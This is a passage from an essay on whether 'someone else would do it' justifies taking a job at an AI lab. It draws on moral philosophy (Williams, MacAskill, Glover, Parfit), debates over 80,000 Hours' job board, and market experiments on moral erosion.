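In a footnote to his post about joining Anthropic, Carlsmith says that joining a harmful institution, even with good results, might conflict with a decision theory that takes correlated choices into account. He adds that it might also conflict with a policy the person would have chosen in advance, knowing less about their own position. In the 60-candidate example, this means choosing a policy before knowing whether one would be the fifth person to refuse or the fifty-fifth. Carlsmith has a fairly strong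 intuition that some people he knows at AI companies are acting rightly even by these standards, though he doesn't try to prove it.

In another footnote he considers whether Anthropic should drop out of the race because it would want every lab to do so. He objects that some developers say they would continue whatever anyone else did, even if offered a coordinated agreement to stop. Anthropic's choice isn't evidence about theirs and doesn't come from the same reasoning, so the choices aren't correlated in the way the argument needs. He notes that, under some theories, Anthropic might have to follow the policy these developers would adopt if they had better views, but he finds this less natural.

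When one company refuses a contract alone, the buyer can turn to others, as the Pentagon did after a dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic declined to sign a deal without guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Google, OpenAI and five other companies then agreed to let the Pentagon put their technology to "any lawful use" in classified work, according to Lovely in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*.

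Carlsmith's point applies to job candidates too. The 90 unconcerned people in the example don't share the engineer's reasoning, so her refusal is no evidence of what they will do. That is why only ten posts would go unfilled even if all 60 worried candidates refused. If there were 100 unconcerned candidates, a unanimous refusal by the worried ones would leave no posts unfilled and would only remove worried people from the staff. In a field with few qualified people, such as training the largest models, there may be far fewer unconcerned candidates than posts, and a joint refusal could then have a large effect.

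### A call for everyone to stop recommending lab jobs

An organisation that advises thousands of people directly influences many decisions at once, so it doesn't have to rely on correlation. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, made this argument in a discussion in February 2024. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (Ellen, 2024) argued that safety research inside the labs helps them sell products and recruit idealistic engineers. A reader asked why it would be worse for a job to go to someone from effective altruism, the movement 80,000 Hours is part of, than to an outsider.

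Ellen answered that treating the matter only as an individual decision was too limiting, and compared it to a protest, which works better when many people show up. If 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending lab jobs and said openly that the labs hadn't kept their side of the bargain on safety, Ellen argued, a whole community would see that it might need to start restricting the labs' work. Ellen would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join the labs. This reverses the strong version of the argument, because Ellen accepts that the replacement would care less but expects them also to be less able and to make the lab look less respectable.

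One reply made the strong version of the argument, which adds that the replacement would be less skilled. That may be true of one refusal, but Ellen had asked what would happen if the whole community stopped. And if the work does harm, a less skilled replacement is an advantage. But Ellen didn't estimate how many candidates would follow the advice. In the example with the smaller gap, persuading 30 of the 60 to stay away makes things worse unless the public stand also changes how governments or other engineers treat the labs.

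Benjamin Hilton replied for 80,000 Hours that it disagreed about safety research, and that even a non-safety job at a lab could be the best step for some readers. Another reader asked whether the charity improved the companies' reputations by listing their jobs. That effect wouldn't depend on who fills the job, so the replacement argument doesn't apply. 80,000 Hours endorses a rule against work that mainly speeds up powerful AI, calling it "pretty reasonable" while nobody knows how to build such AI safely, but it allows exceptions.

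Ellen had been privately asking the charity to change its job board since 2023, and had objected to listings for IT support and product engineering at the labs. The charity removed one software job. In July 2024, after the resignations at OpenAI, Raemon (2024) made a narrower request publicly in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*. Raemon accepted that some individuals might be right to work there, but thought that doing so usefully took unusual skill and judgement, so sending a steady stream of people from a public list was a bad idea. On this view, one could advise a particular friend to work at OpenAI and still oppose a policy of sending strangers there.

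Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, replied that it had already limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. He argued that keeping a model from leaking is good for the world even if the company is reckless. He said he would consider removing a team from the board if it published no relevant safety research within about a year. Raemon thought Barnes trusted OpenAI's job descriptions too much, since the company had broken its promise to give the superalignment team computing power.

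The board has since moved further towards AI. 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announces that the board will no longer list senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It says about 88 per cent of users since the previous year had clicked only or mostly on AI-related roles. The board's policy on lab jobs could therefore affect a good part of the worried candidate pool, though the announcement doesn't discuss those jobs.

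### Organised refusal

Candidates could reduce the risk of a half-successful boycott by making their promises conditional. In the example with the smaller gap, each of the 60 could sign a pledge to decline that takes effect only if at least 54 sign. If too few sign, they can all still apply, and if enough do, the result is better than if nobody had refused. Somebody would first have to find the 60 and estimate the concern gap well enough to know that refusal was the right aim. The lab could also defeat the pledge by raising pay.

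People who already work at a lab are easier to find and harder to replace at short notice. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* contrasts them with workers at companies like Starbucks, which have an almost unlimited supply of replacements. The essay argues that top AI researchers could strike even over safety questions unrelated to their working conditions. They would lose their legal protection against dismissal, but a lab would be reluctant to fire dozens of people each worth tens of millions of dollars.

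In May 2026, Google DeepMind's UK staff became the first at a leading lab to vote to unionise. They wanted to stop the company supplying AI for military use (Bansal, 2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*). Google still made its deal with the Pentagon, so the vote shows that lab employees can organise around an ethical aim, but it doesn't yet show that they can achieve it.

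They may not have long to try. Lovely points out that AI researchers are working to make themselves obsolete, and that if they succeed, they will lose their bargaining power first. In the example, if AI agents could do the work of the ten missing employees and caused as much harm as unconcerned engineers would, a unanimous refusal would no longer reduce the lab's output. Total harm would be 90 units, more than in any row of the table.

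## Whether it matters morally that someone else would do it

Suppose the lab would certainly fill the post, and the engineer's replacement would do more harm in it than she would. If only results matter, she should accept. Many people would still hesitate, and philosophers have argued for half a century about whether that hesitation reflects a reason to refuse or is only a feeling.

### George and Jim

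Bernard Williams gave the argument its best-known case in *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, has poor health and can't find work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. When George objects, the older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him and the job would go to a rival with no such scruples, who would probably pursue the research with more zeal. He admits that he is making the offer partly because this rival alarms him.

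A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they produce overall, would think it obvious that George should accept. Williams pairs George's case with that of Jim, a botanist who walks into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The captives beg Jim to accept.

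Williams argues against *negative responsibility*, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. He agrees that Jim could have prevented the deaths, but denies that Jim's refusal makes Pedro shoot. The captain would be lying if he said that Jim had left him no alternative. The soldiers have their own plans, and Jim's refusal only gives them an opportunity to carry them out.

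Williams uses George's case to make a point about integrity, by which he means that people act from their own deepest convictions. People build their lives around certain commitments, and George's opposition to these weapons may be one of them. A utilitarian has to treat it as one satisfaction among many, which George should give up whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would lead to a better outcome. What George does with his life would then depend on his rival's zeal. Williams thinks it absurd to demand this of him.

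Williams also rejects two easier arguments for the same conclusion, that guilt would make George miserable and that he would set a bad example. If taking the job is right, the guilt is a mistake, and a consistent utilitarian should give it little or no weight. George is also too obscure to set an example. So an engineer who declines because she would feel terrible has a weaker case than one who declines because she thinks the work is wrong.

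He concludes that George should refuse and that Jim should probably shoot, though he denies that anyone can settle Jim's case just by counting deaths. He leaves open why the difference between one's own projects and other people's seems to matter less for Jim, but raises the possibility that it matters whether the people at risk are actual and present, or hypothetical, future or elsewhere. Jim can see the captives, whereas George's victims would be unknown people in a war that might never happen.

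The engineer is somewhere between the two. If she is right about the danger, it threatens nearly everyone, including her family, but nobody knows whether or when the harm will come. Her commitment may also differ from George's. If she cares most about preventing a catastrophe, and the job really would make one less likely, taking it doesn't betray that commitment. If she has spent years arguing that nobody should build this technology, taking the job probably does betray her commitment. She is also likely to have other job offers, whereas Williams conceded that examples like George's arbitrarily limit a person's options.

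### When no victim is worse off

MacAskill grants that Williams is right about George but thinks many other disreputable jobs are different. He defends people who take a well-paid job to give much of the money away. He asks what they have most altruistic reason to do, a narrower question than what they ought to do overall. He also excludes "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing and child trafficking.

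In MacAskill's main example, Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. Carbon dioxide harms everyone a little wherever it comes from, so the harm to each victim depends on the total. If someone else would otherwise do the job and cause at least as much pollution, Sophie makes nobody worse off, and her donations make some people better off. MacAskill says that if the world's worst-off people understood the facts, every one of them would ask her to take the job. He therefore likens her to Jim rather than to a surgeon who kills a patient and gives the organs to five others, since that patient would otherwise have lived.

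Human extinction is like carbon dioxide in this respect. Extinction would kill everyone, so if the engineer makes it less likely, she improves everyone's chance of surviving without making one group less safe to protect another.

Most other harms that a lab might cause would fall on different people depending on who took the job, because two engineers would build slightly different models with different faults. With her in the job, a criminal might use a model to shut down a hospital in one city, while with her replacement it would have been a hospital in another. Even if she prevents more attacks than she allows, some people suffer who would have been safe if he had got the job. If her caution delays a model that would have helped to find a drug, some patients die waiting for it, and they would have been better off with her careless replacement.

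MacAskill also sees no reason to think that Sophie would cause more pollution than her replacement. But a lab usually chooses an engineer because it expects her to get more done than the other candidates.

The cases also differ in consent. The captives beg Jim to shoot, the consent of MacAskill's victims is only hypothetical, and the public has never agreed to the risks that AI labs take. If people could choose only between the engineer and someone more careless, they would probably choose her. But well-informed people might prefer that she refuse the job and tell a newspaper why, or help to draft a law, and asking them to choose between two candidates wouldn't show that. A supporter of the replacement argument can fairly reply that her refusal wouldn't give the public a say either. The lack of consent is therefore a stronger objection to what the lab is doing than to her joining it, unless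 she thinks it wrong to take any part in imposing such a risk.

### Harm as a side effect

If taking a job changes who gets hurt, MacAskill requires that the worker not intend the harm, even if she foresees it. His example is a trader who speculates on wheat to raise money for charity. Her trading causes price swings that hurt poor people, though not the same people another trader would have hurt. If she does less harm than her replacement, MacAskill compares her to someone who diverts a runaway train from a track with five people on it to a track with one. She then has a reason to take the job even if it pays no more than a harmless one. If she does as much harm or more, he compares her to a pilot who bombs a munitions factory knowing that some civilians will die. The good must then greatly exceed the harm, so it would not be enough to save 101 people by killing 100 civilians.

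Almost everyone at an AI lab meets the condition about intention, because hardly anyone there wants a catastrophe. But the replacement meets it too, as do most people in most harmful industries, so the condition doesn't help much in telling good reasons for joining from bad ones.

The comparison with the train also works only if the lab would fill the post anyway. The person at the switch finds the train already moving, but if the post might otherwise stay empty, the engineer may be helping to create the danger.

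*If you want to do the most good*, a reply to MacAskill from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, objects that the replacement argument has no moral limit and could justify anything from dealing drugs to dropping a nuclear bomb. MacAskill excludes the worst careers on the practical grounds that decent people couldn't bring themselves to pursue them, and that anyone who did would give philanthropy a bad name. The reply counters that people who think of themselves as good commit terrible crimes, and that reputation is a poor guide, since bankers have a bad one and drug dealers are heroes in some places.

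In the comments, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed a firmer distinction. He argued that law-abiding bankers can appeal to replacement but contract killers can't, because the killers directly violate people's rights, whereas the bankers at most cause harm indirectly, as part of a larger system. The post's author responded with a case in which ten hitmen each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill by itself.

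Like the hitmen, the engineer contributes a small part of something that might kill people, but like the bankers, she wants nobody dead. To apply Chappell's distinction to her, we need to know whether exposing people to a risk violates their rights. Few people think drivers wrong pedestrians by exposing them to a small risk every day, but an engineer who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone can't easily compare her work to driving.

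### Schindler and Engels

Oskar Schindler ran factories that made mess kits and later ammunition for the Nazis, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill argues that critics who think it is always wrong to work for an immoral organisation have to explain why nearly everyone admires Schindler.

Schindler's example supports the engineer less than it seems to. He knew whose lives he was saving, and he deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another manager would have. MacAskill gives this inefficiency as one reason to admire him. An engineer who did the same would have to deceive her manager about her work and risk losing her influence and then her job. Most people who use the replacement argument plan to do the technical work well, partly so that colleagues will listen to them.

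Friedrich Engels, a communist, worked at his family's capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to support Karl Marx. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have. He holds that integrity counts against a job only if the person has a deep commitment against it that doesn't rest on a mistake. A climate campaigner may feel hostile to oil companies because the people who work for them usually damage the climate. If she could do more against climate change by working for one and donating her pay, her hostility is misplaced, and integrity requires her to revise it.

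That reasoning seems to apply to George too. He presumably opposes chemical weapons because of what they do to people, and he would slow their development by taking the job. If the campaigner's reluctance is a mistake, George's looks like one too. Yet MacAskill accepts Williams's judgement about him. A defender of integrity could answer that George is committed to not making such weapons himself, as well as to there being fewer of them. Whether Engels is a good model for the engineer depends on whether the engineer has such a commitment.

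### Glover on making no difference

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), Jonathan Glover accepts that the argument sometimes works, but thinks people use it too readily. He first considers the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed no one, though the villagers go just as hungry. Glover argues that when many small acts add up to a noticeable harm, each act counts as a fraction of that harm. By the same reasoning, an engineer who brings a dangerous model forward by only a few minutes still does some harm.

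Glover's bean example doesn't answer someone who truly makes no difference because another person would do exactly the same. People often reply, "What if everyone did that?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, Glover argues that this reply usually fails. A full description of the weapons scientist's choice includes the fact that somebody equally qualified would take the job if he refused. If everyone in exactly that position accepted, the result would be no worse than if he alone did. Ignoring what other people will do can be disastrous, as when a country disarms alone because it would be good if every country disarmed.

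He thinks the appeal to fairness fails too. If one of the people pushing a car uphill stops, the others have to push harder, but nobody finds it harder to vote because a neighbour stayed at home. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the paper, points out that unfairness might be bad even when it burdens nobody. The engineer may not need that reply, because if other worried candidates are turning down lab jobs together, her taking one would make their sacrifice less effective, much as the person who stops pushing undermines the others' effort.

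Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who declines can look for more useful research. A refusal on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues, whereas a rival who fails to get the job will just complain about the shortage of posts. Someone who accepts will seem hypocritical when campaigning against such work. A scientist who takes the job planning to do as little as possible has to lie all the time, and may find it hard not to lie outside work too.

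Some of these effects depend on other people knowing about the refusal. An engineer who privately declines an offer and gives no reason has little influence on what her colleagues think of the work. Glover also admits that side effects can be too weak to justify refusing, as with an obscure scientist who has a large family and almost no chance of other work. He thinks that scientist should accept the job.

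He resists two ways of avoiding that conclusion. One is to prohibit some acts absolutely, but the list would have to be very long, from weapons research to failing to vote, and he sees no principle for deciding what goes on it. He calls the other the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover objects that other people suffer so that the speaker can keep his hands clean. He recalls a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel tries to pull a wicked old woman from a lake of fire with an onion, the one thing she ever gave away. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them off, shouting that it is her onion, and it breaks.

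He also replies to Williams that a person can feel revulsion at experiments on animals, think about what medicine gains from them, and decide that the revulsion was excessive, without losing their integrity. This shows that not every reluctance deserves respect, but it is less effective against Williams's actual subject, convictions that a person still takes seriously after thinking them over.

Glover suspects that people confuse judging an act with judging the person who does it. We might admire Jim if he said he couldn't bring himself to shoot, and still think he chose wrongly. We would admire him much less if he said he had read an article by Bernard Williams and had to preserve his integrity at the cost of nineteen lives.

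Glover concludes that people who rightly accept the argument should sometimes keep quiet about it, since others would use it to favour themselves. Looking back in 2015 on how 80,000 Hours had presented replaceability, Todd similarly wrote that it might have been better not to draw attention to it.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

Todd's example of shooting a man just before a hitman does is a problem for anyone who judges acts only by their results, because the shooting looks like murder even though the victim loses at most a moment of life.

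Derek Parfit (1984) argued that an act which makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because of what a group does together. Suppose two men shoot someone at the same instant, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither man makes the victim worse off, since the other bullet would have killed him anyway. Parfit held that each still acts wrongly, because he belongs to a group who together do harm. He defined that group as the smallest set of people such that, if they had all acted differently, the victim would have escaped. Without the word "smallest", the group could include people who had nothing to do with the shooting, since the victim would also have escaped if they and the gunmen had all acted differently.

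In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks a man into drinking poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save someone else's life, but only in a way that kills the poisoned man at once and without pain. Parfit thinks that Y should do it, and that X is the real murderer even though Y does the killing, because only X could have prevented the man's death by acting differently.

Taken literally, this rule excuses the engineer too easily. A chief executive could cancel a dangerous model alone, but an engineer whom the lab can replace could not. The smallest group that could stop the model is therefore just the chief executive, and the rule implies that everyone who merely carried out the plan is innocent.

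Parfit later gave up the idea. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, he wrote that "the mistake was mine". He now said that the two gunmen act wrongly together but that neither does so individually, if "wrongly" means failing to do what would be best given all the facts. Blame depends instead on what each man had reason to believe and was trying to do. If neither knew about the other, both attempted murder. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because he made it likely that the other would shoot. Two murderers don't deserve half the blame each, because there is no fixed amount of blame to divide between them.

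Another point in the draft counts against the weak version of the replacement argument. Parfit thinks a consequentialist should hold back when doing so can't make things worse and would make them better if enough others did the same, as long as there is the slightest chance that they will. An engineer with an identical replacement is in that position, so unless the lab is certain to fill the post, she needs some positive reason to accept, such as the pay or what she would do with it. This objection doesn't apply to the strong version, because there declining might make things worse.

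*Overdetermination and Obligation* argues against Parfit's 1984 view and suggests that, in such cases, people's intentions determine whether they act wrongly. On that view, one engineer might be right to take a post to limit the harm, while another would be wrong to take it for the money, even if both did identical work. Glover would probably say that this is a difference between the people, not between their actions. The view would also make whether an engineer may take the post depend on her motives, which she may not judge well when the salary is high.

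### Degrees of complicity

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat blame as a matter of degree, whereas both Parfit's rule and strict prohibitions sort people into the guilty and the innocent. Complicity is contributing to a wrong that someone else commits, and they think a person who does so knowingly is complicit even without sharing the wrongdoer's aims or joining in the plan. How much blame the contributor deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible they are for contributing to it, how much they contribute and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the framework, adds that it matters how close the contribution is to the harm and whether anyone can reverse it.

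If an AI lab is doing wrong by exposing the public to a grave risk, the person who designs its largest training run is more complicit than the person who arranges the engineers' travel. A safety researcher who hopes the lab never builds superintelligence shares less of its purpose than a colleague who is eager to build it.

However, the worried engineer thinks the work might kill everyone and does it anyway. A replacement who has good reason to think the work is safe is less responsible for making the same contribution. She could therefore do less harm than he would and still deserve more blame. A consequentialist will say this shows why people shouldn't choose jobs to avoid blame.

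Being replaceable doesn't remove complicity either. Someone who drives the getaway car has contributed to the robbery even if three other people had offered to drive. But Lepora and Goodin describe the blame as *pro tanto*, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. The engineer can therefore admit that she would be complicit and still conclude that she should join. If the lab's work is justified, she would not be complicit in any wrong.

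### What each would need to know

Before accepting, a consequentialist would need the best available estimates for every term in the formula, including easily forgotten side effects, such as whether anyone would notice her refusal and how several years in the job would affect her honesty and willingness to object. MacAskill recognises that people burn out in jobs they hate or gradually adopt their colleagues' values. He suggests that someone who plans to donate try the job for a year or two and announce the plan so widely that abandoning it would be embarrassing. A public promise to resign if the lab broke a particular safety commitment could work the same way.

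For someone who believes in strict prohibitions, the likelihood that someone else would fill the job is irrelevant. She needs to know what her rule forbids and what she would be doing each day. A rule against helping to impose a serious risk of death on people who haven't agreed to it would probably forbid planning a larger training run, but might allow testing a finished model for dangerous abilities. She would then have to find out whether a manager could move her from testing to training. She also has to decide how large a risk must be for the rule to apply, preferably before the salary can influence her decision.

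A defender of integrity would learn more from asking what she is committed to, and why, than from studying the labour market. If she is committed to preventing a catastrophe, she needs good evidence that the job serves that aim, and she should know what would make her leave. If she is committed to never helping to build a system that could cause one, it doesn't matter how careless the next candidate is.

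## How people use the argument in experiments

The replacement argument is unusually hard for an engineer to judge fairly, because the person making it nearly always gains from its conclusion. The job offers her a large salary and interesting work, and the argument removes the main objection to accepting it. She also rarely learns whether the argument was true, because once she takes the job, nobody sees how careless the runner-up would have been.

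Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) give a political example of the argument in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. In October 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, opposed a motion to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia, arguing that other Western countries with fewer scruples would happily take over the trade. Parliament could have tested that claim only by stopping the sales. In a laboratory, economists can decide what happens when a participant refuses, and can pay participants for correctly guessing what the others will do.

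### Mice, markets and repetition

Much of this research follows a 2013 experiment in which Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn €10 to let a healthy young mouse be gassed. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46 per cent took the money. In a second version, a buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on how to split €20, and a mouse died if they reached a deal. Of 36 sellers, 72 per cent would accept €10 or less. When seven buyers faced nine sellers, 76 per cent of people were willing to trade and the average price fell to €5.10, according to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013).

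The replacement argument could apply only in the largest market, and mainly to sellers. That market had two more sellers than buyers, so a seller who refused to trade could expect another to step in, whereas a buyer who refused could save a mouse. According to BioEdge, Szech offered several explanations for the results, including shared guilt and seeing other people break the same moral rule.

Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. A blogger objected in Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) that this conclusion implies a lasting change in people, which the experiments couldn't show. Breyer and Weimann argued in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (2013) that the results support the opposite conclusion.

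Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, found that the comparison was uneven because people deciding alone had chosen once, while the traders had ten rounds and counted as willing if they gave in during any of them. The researchers ran both the individual and the trading versions with one round and with ten. In Zurich, 404 people chose between a share of 20 Swiss francs and a 60-franc donation that would pay for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table gives the proportion who would accept 10 francs or less instead of the donation, counting anyone who did so at least once in the ten-round versions.

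| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two-person market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market had no detectable effect, but repeating the decision had a large one. About 60 per cent of the people who decided ten times outside a market changed their price at least once. At their strictest, they were as scrupulous as people who chose only once, but they didn't stay that strict. That is some reason to worry about a job, where people face similar choices for years.

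However, this result is not evidence for or against the replacement argument. In a two-person market, either trader can save the donation by refusing to trade, so neither can say that someone else would have taken the money.

### Groups in which nobody feels decisive

Falk and colleagues put 128 people into groups of eight and gave each person the choice between €10 and nothing. If even one member took the money, eight mice died, so no one could save them just by refusing. In these groups, 58.6 per cent of people took the money, compared with 46 per cent of people deciding alone about one mouse, and the mice died in all 16 groups.

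The evidence from the mice is fairly weak by itself. The difference is only just statistically significant, and the people deciding alone appear to be the same 124 as in the 2013 study. But Falk and colleagues found a larger difference when they replaced each mouse with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7 per cent kept €10, compared with 58.3 per cent of those in groups of eight. When they made the choice again, the figure rose to about 71 per cent in the groups but hardly changed among people deciding alone.

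A member of a group was decisive only if all seven others refused the money. The less likely members thought this was, the more often they took the money. Observers with no stake in the outcome gave similar estimates, so members don't seem to have invented a convenient belief. Members greatly overestimated their chance of being decisive, so more accurate beliefs would probably have made them take the money more often.

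In another version, the eight members chose one after another, and each knew whether someone had already destroyed the group's donation. Of the 153 people who chose after it was gone, and so could achieve nothing by refusing the money, 145 took it.

In the first round, 13 of the 30 people who went first took the money. They then saw nearly everyone after them take it too, but never learned what those people would have done if the donation had still been intact. The other 17 refused, and 15 of them learned that someone later in line had taken the money. When the groups repeated the exercise, 23 of the 30 who went first took it.

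### How the belief makes itself true

Suppose a participant thinks that saving the eight mice is worth c euros, and that each of the seven others will refuse the money with probability r. Her refusal saves the mice with probability r⁷ and costs her €10. If she cares only about results, she takes the money when:

**r⁷ × c < 10**

If 54 per cent of people refuse, as they did when deciding alone, r⁷ is about 0.013. She should then refuse only if saving the mice is worth more than about €750 to her, so many people who would have refused alone now have a reason to accept. In the actual groups only 41 per cent refused, which lowers r⁷ to about 0.002 and raises the threshold to about €4,800. Each person who accepts makes the others' refusals less likely to save the mice, which gives them more reason to accept too.

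Falk and colleagues used people's choices and beliefs to estimate where this process would end. They estimated that about 14 per cent of people would refuse the money whatever the others did, and that in groups of eight nearly everybody else would eventually take it. In groups of three, the same people with the same values could end up with either 14 per cent or about 86 per cent taking the money, depending on what they expected of one another.

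The participants did badly by their own standards. The researchers estimate that saving eight mice was worth an average of €71 to each person. A group of eight therefore gave up something worth about €570 to its members combined, in return for at most €80.

Job candidates could fall into the same trap. Suppose a lab has three suitable candidates for a post, and each would refuse it if there were at least a one-in-four chance that the post would then stay empty. If each thinks that each of the others would refuse with probability 0.6, the chance that both would refuse is 0.36, so all three refuse. If each puts the probability at 0.4, the chance is 0.16, so all three accept. In either case, the candidates see the others do what they had thought more likely. Outsiders can see who works at a lab but seldom hear who turned it down, which probably pushes candidates towards the lower estimate of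 how likely others are to refuse.

### Markets where anyone can step in

In the mouse experiment nobody took a refuser's place, because one selfish person was enough to do all the harm. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman studied a situation closer to a job candidate's in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024). They recruited 1,022 people at Dutch universities over three rounds of sessions, and most of them traded in markets of five buyers and five sellers. Each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The first trades were very profitable, but the last gave the buyer and seller only 20 cents to share.

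The main comparison was between three markets that differed in how much each person could trade.

| Most trades one person could make | Share of possible trades made | Traders who tried to make the least profitable trades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (of 5 in the market) | 75.5% | 16% |
| 3 (of 15) | 78.3% | 32% |
| 15 (of 15) | 99.0% | 83% |

When each person could make only a limited number of trades, anyone who held back reduced the total number of possible trades. Without a limit, someone else could make the trade instead, and nearly all restraint disappeared. When people from the unlimited market decided alone, only 9 per cent of them would cancel a donation for 20 cents.

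Ziegler and colleagues tested whether a few unscrupulous traders had produced this result by making all the trades that others declined. They formed groups only of people with middling concern for the donations, and told them so. These groups still made 99.8 per cent of the possible trades. In the original unlimited market, 72 per cent of the more scrupulous half joined in even for the last 20 cents.

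To check that beliefs were causing this, the researchers showed half of a group of 200 traders the results of an earlier session in which most people had tried to make the 13th trade, and the other half the results of one in which nobody had. The first group expected about 7.3 of the nine others to try, and the second about 3.6. Among those who had to move first, 70 per cent of the first group tried to trade, compared with 44 per cent of the second. The effect weakened later, as people watched their own market continue. This is still the best evidence that expecting to be replaced makes people less willing to refuse, because the two groups differed only in what they had been shown.

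Ziegler and colleagues describe a "self-fulfilling cycle" in which traders expect others to act selfishly and turn out to be right, even if the others are decent people reasoning the same way. Afterwards, traders underestimated how much their peers cared about the vaccines. One participant wrote, "Today, my faith in humanity has taken a giant blow." Some of the traders who disappointed this participant may have felt the same way.

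The results also reopened the dispute over whether markets in general weaken restraint. Over four rounds, 59 per cent of people deciding alone cancelled at least one donation for €1.50 or less, compared with 89 per cent of those who could make one trade per round. Bartling and colleagues had found no such gap in their two-person market. Whichever result holds up, people showed less restraint in the unlimited market than when they were limited to one trade per round.

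### Whether social norms limit the excuse

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, ran a series of experiments to see when people use the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will", which they call the replacement excuse. In the 2017 version, they reported that people didn't use it when a social norm condemned the selfish act, but that when no norm did, people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so instead. In the published version, they say only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse.

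That is hard to reconcile with the results from the unlimited market. Traders there rated cancelling a donation as somewhat inappropriate, about as people in the other markets did, yet they cancelled nearly all the donations. The norm may have been too weak to stop them, or it may have lost its influence as traders watched one another break it repeatedly.

Engineers have no settled norm about working at an AI lab. Some of the engineer's friends may think it admirable and others unforgivable. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, people are most likely to use the excuse in situations like hers.

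### An excuse in one sentence

In all the experiments so far, people who thought their refusal would change little were usually right. In *Excuse My Behavior*, a preliminary draft, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) tested whether merely suggesting the excuse has an effect. They asked 2,369 people in Germany to choose between a cheap option with high carbon emissions and a more expensive, cleaner one, such as an €85 flight from Munich to Paris or a €110 train ride. The journeys were imaginary, but the researchers acted on one of the choices for one participant in five. Choosing the flight earned the participant €25, and choosing the train triggered a donation to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 156 kilograms.

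Some participants read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. This didn't change the actual consequences of their choice, because the donation would go ahead whatever anyone else chose. They still chose the flight 5.5 percentage points more often than participants who weren't shown the sentence. The sentence had a similar but less certain effect on a choice between cotton shirts, and the researchers detected no effect on a choice between apples.

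The excuse may have had a smaller effect than that. Another group read only the background facts, including that seats were still available and that other people faced the same decision, and chose the flight 3.4 points more often than those who read nothing. Adding the excuse therefore made a difference of only about two points, which could easily be chance. A different excuse, that the seat might otherwise stay empty, raised the figure by 12.1 points. People seem to find it easier to excuse taking the flight by saying the seat might go to waste than by saying someone else would take it.

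Participants were also too pessimistic about one another. On average, they guessed that 53 per cent of people would choose the flight, but 35 per cent did.

In Holzmann (2026), *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence*, total emissions rose when two shoppers shared a market instead of one having it alone. The evidence suggests that emissions rose because one shopper bought what the other had left, not because either expected to be replaced. Similarly, someone else can take a job that a candidate refuses, even if nobody involved has thought of the replacement argument.

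### From €10 to a career

In these experiments the replacement was never worse than the person replaced. The mice died, or UNICEF lost its €1.50, whoever took the money. The results therefore concern the weak version of the argument. A candidate with good evidence that her replacement would be more careless isn't making the traders' mistake, and may not be making a mistake at all.

The reassuring finding about honest beliefs may not apply to the engineer either. Participants guessed how a few other people would behave in a simple game, often earned money for being right, and in some cases saw the answer within minutes. The engineer has to estimate how a stranger would behave over several years in a job she wants, and nobody pays her to be accurate or will ever show her the answer. Self-serving beliefs are more likely in her situation than in the experiments.

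The stakes are also far larger for the engineer, which could make her either more careful or more tempted. She may give up several hundred thousand dollars a year, compared with €10 for a student in the experiment. Unlike the student, who decides anonymously and goes home, she has weeks to think, can ask for advice and has a reputation to consider. She may also doubt that the work is harmful, whereas the experimenters told participants exactly what would happen.

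The collective trap does carry over to jobs at AI labs, because it doesn't depend on small stakes or bad people. It is weaker when people are hard to replace, as the traders with a limit were. A senior researcher whose post might stay empty for a year is more like those traders than the ones in the unlimited market.

### Checks for a candidate

The engineer can start by asking the employer who is next in line. She can ask how long the post has been open, how many other candidates passed the final interview and, as Todd suggested, what the team will do if she declines. A recruiter who wants to hire her has a reason to say that nobody else comes close, so that claim is weaker evidence than an admission that two others are ready to start. She can also ask what the runner-up has worked on, though the lab may not tell her. If she can't find out anything about the runner-up, she shouldn't assume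 that he is careless.

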